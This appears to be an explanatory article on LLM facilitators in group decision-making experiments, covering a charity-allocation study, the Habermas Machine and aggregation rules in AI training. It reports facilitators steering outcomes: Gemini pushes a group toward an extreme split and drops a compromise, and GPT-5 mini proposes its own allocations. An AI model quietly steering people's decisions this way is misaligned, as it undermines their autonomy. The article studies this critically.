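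The principles-based facilitator also partly worked against the outcome the study measured. The problem it diagnosed most often, 636 times, was agreement that came too early or without reasons, and it usually responded by checking whether people really agreed. This may improve the discussion, but it takes time. In one published transcript, three people started with fairly similar splits, each putting the women's charity first. The facilitator asked what had influenced them, then whether anyone wanted to build on another person's idea, then how the others felt about one member's suggestion. The timer ran out before they agreed on any numbers.

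Parisi and colleagues chose the five-minute limit to represent quick team meetings and committee votes, where hiring a facilitator would rarely be worthwhile. The result may not hold for an hour-long discussion, in which a question that slows people down might help later. Parisi and colleagues also expect facilitation to help more when members hold different information or have conflicting interests. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for the prediction about different information. In that study, the facts needed for a hiring decision were split among three people, and LLM facilitation raised the share of groups that unanimously chose the right candidate from 32.6% to 56.5%.

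### Steering without more agreement

Although groups agreed no more than before, their average final allocations to the Global Fund for Women were 5.5 percentage points lower with the principles-based facilitator than without a facilitator, and 3.8 points lower with the summariser. In Study 1, groups with Gemini gave relatively more to the International Fund for Animal Welfare, although the comparison is with unfacilitated groups from Study 2.

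These percentages are shares of a single round's budget, not of the whole $7,200. If all groups had had equal weight, the two shifts would have moved roughly $65 away from the women's charity, which received $712 from Study 2. That is a small sum, but a city using the same kind of facilitator for a participatory budget would be dividing much more money.

Parisi and colleagues suggest that facilitators steer groups by restating outlying proposals. Repeating a number that one person mentioned in passing makes it more prominent, and may make it sound more official. In one Study 1 transcript, Bear suggested giving 40% to each of two animal charities and 20% to one for orphans. Alligator had chosen 50%, 50% and nothing, but added, "I can definitely change". Gemini repeated both proposals and asked whether the orphans should get anything. Bear offered to move to 50% each, and Gemini then kept asking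 the group to confirm the 50/50/0 split until everyone accepted it. All three participants had favoured animals from the start, but Gemini made the most extreme version of that preference the proposal under discussion and never offered the group Bear's original compromise as an option.

In another discussion, GPT-5 mini went further and proposed three splits before anyone had suggested a number. One participant picked one of them. The prompt for Study 1 didn't prohibit the model from proposing its own splits, but the prompts for Study 2 did.

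Restating proposals is a plausible cause, but it doesn't fully account for the main result. The summariser's job was to recap what people had said, yet the principles-based facilitator produced the larger shift. Repetition also wouldn't push money away from one particular charity unless people's unusual proposals for it tended to be low. Asking for reasons may also hurt causes that people find harder to describe. A member of one unfacilitated group complained that the women's charity was "too vague", but nobody has tested this explanation. One way to test whether restating proposals caused the shift would be to count how often the facilitators repeated high and low proposals for each charity.

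The researchers call the steering analysis exploratory, and nine charities and two facilitators gave them 18 chances to find a difference. They report p < 0.001 for the women's charity, which would remain significant after correcting for 18 tests. However, three people who have just agreed on a split will give nearly identical answers, so if the test counted them as independent observations, the p-value is too small. The comparison also uses only final allocations, so it doesn't account for chance differences in what people favoured before they talked. A repeat of the study that specified the women's charity in advance and analysed groups rather than individuals would test whether the effect is real.

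Even then, it wouldn't show that steering is unique to AI. The study had no human facilitators, and a person who repeats an extreme proposal might have the same influence. Parisi and colleagues answer that human facilitators would cost too much for five-minute meetings, and that their varying styles would make the conditions harder to compare. That justifies leaving them out when the choice is between an LLM and no facilitator. But a citizens' assembly that already employs human facilitators mainly needs to know how an LLM compares with them.

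### Praise for inclusion

Participants in Study 2 clearly preferred having a facilitator (p < 0.001), especially those who said they cared about how the money was divided. But the preference was far from universal. Coders found 239 mentions of how well the group already agreed among the reasons for choosing the unfacilitated round. If each came from a different person, at least 35% of participants preferred no facilitator. Two of the three rounds had a facilitator, so even someone choosing at random would pick a facilitated round two-thirds of the time.

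Many people who liked the facilitators praised them for including everyone. According to the abstract, this was the primary reason for preferring them, but that is true only if the answers for both facilitators are combined. People who preferred the summariser mentioned structure more often than inclusiveness (141 mentions to 90), and people who preferred the principles-based facilitator mentioned good questions more often than inclusiveness (134 to 106).

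The transcripts show no sign that participation became more equal. The principles-based facilitator chose 251 times, about once per discussion, to invite quiet members to speak, yet the variance in messages per member hardly changed. People sent about one fewer message per discussion when a facilitator was present. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion". The phrase is a little strong, because participation was already fairly even. Members sent about five messages each, with a typical spread of about one and a half. People can also feel included when someone acknowledges their point, even if they speak no more than usual.

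The survey is stronger evidence against the idea that facilitation made people feel included. Participants' average rating for feeling heard was 4.4 with either facilitator and 4.5 without one, a difference too small to mean much. Average satisfaction was 4.5 in all three conditions. The praise came from people explaining why they had preferred a facilitated round, so it doesn't represent all participants.

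The survey doesn't support the claim in Parisi and colleagues' abstract that participants reported greater trust in the process under the conditions where facilitators influenced the outcome. It had no question about trust in the process. The closest question, about feeling comfortable with the LLM in the discussion, applied only to facilitated rounds, so it can't be used to compare them with unfacilitated ones. People preferred having a facilitator, but that doesn't show they trusted the decision more.

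Two members of the team have since worked on a less intrusive facilitator. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026), Liu, Kuo and colleagues had a model use records of real discussions to write and revise its own rules for when to speak. In 462 live conversations, the resulting facilitator spoke about 25% less often than one that followed prompts the researchers wrote. Participants reported less friction, but no significant change in how heard they felt. Every group had a facilitator, so the experiment can't show whether people would have felt just as heard without one.

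## How the platform relates to AI-assisted deliberation and value aggregation

Deliberate Lab is software for running experiments. Those experiments can include a system that helps people deliberate, such as the charity study's facilitators, and a rule that combines many views into one result, such as a vote or an average. A city that wanted residents to divide a budget would need both, and could try them out on Deliberate Lab first. It would have to judge them separately, because the discussion could distort residents' opinions, or the rule could combine them unfairly, even if the other part worked well.

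### The Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine is an AI system that writes statements of common ground for groups who disagree. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) reports tests of the system with 5,734 people in the UK. The researchers were a different Google DeepMind team from the one behind Deliberate Lab, and they ran part of the research, an online citizens' assembly, in spring 2023, before PAIR's public code repository existed.

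The members of a group, usually five, never speak to one another. They take a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16 and spend about 15 minutes on it:

1. Each person privately writes a short opinion.
2. A language model drafts many statements that might express what the group has in common.
3. A second model predicts, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the drafts.
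4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose which drafts the group sees.
5. The members rank those drafts themselves, and the same rule picks a winner.
6. Each person privately criticises the winner. The system uses the criticisms to produce revised statements, and the members rank those too.
7. The members choose between the first winner and the best revision.

The voting rule has to handle the many near-copies of the same statement that language models produce. Suppose three people prefer statement A to statement B, and two prefer B. The model then adds B2, a paraphrase that everyone likes slightly less than B. A Borda count with two points for first place and one for second gives A 6 points and B 7, so B wins although nobody has changed their mind. Tessler and colleagues chose a rule that prevents near-copies from changing the result in this way. *Can AI Mediation Improve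 Democratic Deliberation*, an essay about the system, gives the Schulze method as an example. This method compares the statements two at a time, and A still wins because it beats both B and B2 by three votes to two.

In 75 groups, one extra participant acted as mediator, with some training and the promise of a bonus for writing the better statement. Members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators were not professionals, and this comparison left out the criticism step. In other groups, people preferred the revised statement to the first one about two-thirds of the time. Revision also raised the weight of minority opinions in the statements from 29%, the same as their share of the group, to 36%.

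Unlike the Habermas Machine, which has everyone's opinion before it drafts anything, a mediator in a Deliberate Lab chat joins a free conversation and has to decide when to speak. The charity study's facilitators were general-purpose models with written instructions, whereas Tessler and colleagues trained both of their models on data from earlier participants. The Habermas Machine produces a paragraph that a group can endorse even if it records their disagreements, but the charity groups were rewarded for settling on the same three numbers.

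The Habermas Machine left groups less divided, while the facilitators in the charity study had no significant effect on agreement. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the comparison groups did different things. Tessler and colleagues' unmediated groups only read and rated one another's opinions, and their agreement didn't change. The charity study's unfacilitated groups talked, and that alone brought them closer together. The Habermas Machine therefore did better than having people read and rate opinions, but this doesn't show that it would do better than five people talking. Opinions also converged similarly in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so the procedure may matter more than who writes the statement.

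A researcher could test this on Deliberate Lab, but would probably have to program the predicted election.

### An independent test of live facilitation

In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) put an LLM facilitator into live group chats at Microsoft Research. They used their own platform, GRAIL, and mention Deliberate Lab as a similar tool. Their 1,475 participants formed 281 groups of five, and each group had ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event.

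The researchers created what psychologists call a hidden profile by distributing 30 facts about the cities among the members. With each good fact counting as +1 and each bad one as −1, Eldoron scored 6, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. But the facts each member saw made Myloria look best, so a group could discover Eldoron's advantage only by pooling what its members knew.

Some groups had no help, and some saw a single reminder to share information. Others had a facilitator, either a sixth participant or GPT-4o, which posted every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it. Neither facilitator knew any of the facts.

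| Help | Every member added a new fact | Shared facts favoured Eldoron | Group chose Eldoron |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 60% | 31% |
| Written reminder | 44% | 48% | 21% |
| Human facilitator | 47% | 47% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 63% | 23% |

Groups with GPT-4o brought up 2.9 more distinct facts on average than groups without help (p < 0.001), but the groups' final choices did not differ significantly. At least two in five of the GPT-4o groups put together a case for Eldoron and then chose another city. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that members kept giving more weight to facts about Myloria, the city they had all liked at the start.

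As in the charity study, the facilitator didn't significantly improve groups' outcomes. But GPT-4o drew in people who would otherwise have contributed nothing, while the facilitators in the charity study didn't change participation. GPT-4o addressed someone by name in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the human facilitators, and it is easier to stay silent in a group of five than in a group of three. Some participants disliked being singled out, and groups rated GPT-4o as more distracting than the human facilitators, who were ordinary participants without professional experience.

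The 24-point gain that Córdova and colleagues found in their hiring task is harder to reconcile with this. By a rough calculation, the 8-point drop in Alsobay and colleagues' study has a margin of error of about ±15 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the two results. The hiring task was probably easier, because each member's information pointed to a different candidate and nobody faced a group united behind the wrong one. Its facilitator also spoke only when a model judged it would help, and it could argue for an option the group was neglecting.

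The two teams also scored success differently. Alsobay and colleagues judged a group by its majority's choice, while Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if all three members chose the right candidate. Córdova's facilitated groups were much more likely to be unanimous, whichever candidate they chose. Part of the gain may therefore have come from persuading the one dissenter in groups whose majority was already right.

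### Comparing AI's influence with deliberative polls

The charity study could measure a shift of money away from the women's charity, but it could not determine whether the shift was an improvement. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes deliberative polls as a standard for judging such shifts. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of the public reads balanced briefings, discusses them in small groups, questions experts, and answers the same survey before and after. If an AI system moves opinion in the same direction as a deliberative poll, that is some evidence that its influence is benign.

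Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 Americans chat one to one with one of six models. Three-quarters discussed policy proposals from four deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, and the rest talked about travel. Across 65 proposals, average opinion tended to move after the policy chats the way it had in the polls (p = 0.02 for questions on US policy and 0.01 for questions about chatbots). Opinion changes after the travel chats showed no such association.

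The polls had also brought Democrats and Republicans 0.31 points closer together on a ten-point scale, but the chats did not. Hewitt and colleagues suspect the reason is that models tell people what they want to hear, but did not test this. A simpler possibility is that someone alone with a chatbot never meets a person who disagrees.

Researchers could apply the same idea to group facilitators by giving some charity groups briefings, access to experts and several hours to deliberate, then checking whether those groups also moved money away from the women's charity. If they did, the facilitators' effect would look more like learning. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge the standard's weaknesses: somebody has to choose what goes into the briefings, old polls go out of date, and a model might sometimes inform people better than the poll did.

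### Combining people's values to train a model

AI developers also face an aggregation problem, because people disagree about how a model should behave. One training method, Constitutional AI, uses a written list of principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt to base that list on public input. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, first announced this work in 2023. According to the summary in *C3AI* (2025), members of the public contributed guidelines for AI behaviour through a voting system. Researchers then selected guidelines based on the public's votes, grouped and rewrote them by hand, and trained a model on the resulting principles.

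*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reports that the publicly guided model performed as well as or better than the original, but points out that the process is a form of majority rule. People who are always in the minority could find none of their principles in the result. The votes also didn't fully determine the final text, because four researchers wrote it from the public's input.

A more common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, also contains a less visible voting rule. People compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a reward model that gives each response a score r. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. When fitting the reward model, developers usually assume that a person prefers response y to response z with probability σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

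*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains what this does when people disagree. Suppose the developers have unlimited comparisons and the reward model can give any response any score. The best-fitting model then correctly predicts each response's average win rate. Since a higher score means a higher predicted win rate, the scores rank responses by how often people prefer them to a randomly drawn alternative, which is how a Borda count ranks them.

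A Borda count favours responses that most people find acceptable over ones that some love and others hate. It also has the problem with near-copies, so in the five-voter example, adding the paraphrase B2 to the training comparisons would push B above A. Real reward models learn from limited data and only approximate the Borda count, but they do train on many responses that differ mainly in wording.

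Some developers first reduce each comparison to which response the majority preferred, discarding the size of the majority. Halpern and colleagues point out that this step, which looks like routine data cleaning, changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head contests they win. In the example, that would put A back in first place.

### The cost of disagreeing in the charity study

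Researchers using Deliberate Lab have had to choose aggregation rules too. The leader elections used a ranked vote, and Parisi and colleagues weighted each charity group's average by its consensus score. The simplest rule of this kind gives a charity the share Σ(w × a) / Σw, where a is a group's average share for the charity, w is the group's score, and the sums run over all groups.

Suppose two groups each divide the $7,200 among eye care, orphans and oceans. In the first, all three members choose 60%, 30% and 10%, so the score is 100. In the second, two members choose 10%, 60% and 30%, and the third chooses 40%, 10% and 50%. Eye care gets 20% on average, and the score is about 25.

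If the groups counted equally, eye care would get 40%, or $2,880. With consensus weighting, it gets (100 × 60% + 25 × 20%) / 125 = 52%, or $3,744. The united group has 80% of the influence, so each of its members counts four times as much as each member of the divided group.

The dissenter in the second group caused most of that loss. If the dissenter had copied the other two members, the groups would have had equal weight and eye care would have received 35%. A member therefore has a strong reason to give in. But someone who expects other groups to choose better than the rest of her own group has a reason to hold out, because her refusal reduces her group's influence.

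The actual payouts don't fit this simple formula. Study 1 had 23% of the groups, and their average scores would have let them direct about 21% of the money, but they directed only 13%. Parisi and colleagues may have given high scores extra weight or handled the two studies separately.

The weighting gave participants a reason to take the discussion seriously, which is sensible in an experiment but would be hard to defend for a public budget. A group may be divided because it has the hardest question or the most varied members, so a citizens' assembly that mixed people of different backgrounds at each table could give its most diverse tables the least influence. The rule would also reward a facilitator for raising agreement by any means, because its groups would receive a larger share of the money.

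### What an experiment can settle

A researcher could randomly assign groups to equal or consensus weighting and measure how far people change their views, how much of a minority's first choice remains in the final allocation, and whether people accept a result that goes against them. In Lost at Sea, she could also test which voting rule most often elects the best leader.

But where people want different things, no experiment can show which rule is right. If most participants preferred consensus weighting, that would only be another majority vote, and members of divided groups could still object to it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) similarly argues that AI training has no single true preference to discover, so someone has to choose a rule and justify it.

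The main argument for AI mediation is scale. Citizens' assemblies deliberate well but include few people, and elections, which include everyone, involve little deliberation. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* describes a hypothetical deliberation with 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would find common ground at each table, then within each cluster of ten tables, and then across the clusters. Residents could check the statements at every level. Human facilitators would be expensive at that scale. Alsobay and colleagues found that American professionals typically charge between $1,500 and $3,000 a day.

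The same essay raises several doubts about fairness. The Habermas Machine gives every predicted ranking equal weight, but its predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English, which would give them less influence in practice. Participants might also exaggerate their opinions to pull the statement towards their own views. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of democratic participation, which is hard to do with a procedure that keeps people apart.

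In a representative survey, *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) found that telling people about AI's role made them less willing to join a deliberation and lowered their expectations of its quality. Experience might soften this, since participants in Alsobay and colleagues' study tended to prefer whichever kind of facilitation they had just had, but people who decline never get that experience. If the people who decline are those who distrust AI, the assembly is unrepresentative from the start, and no voting rule can restore the missing views. Researchers would have to vary the invitation to measure this loss, because everyone who reaches Deliberate Lab's lobby has already decided to take part.
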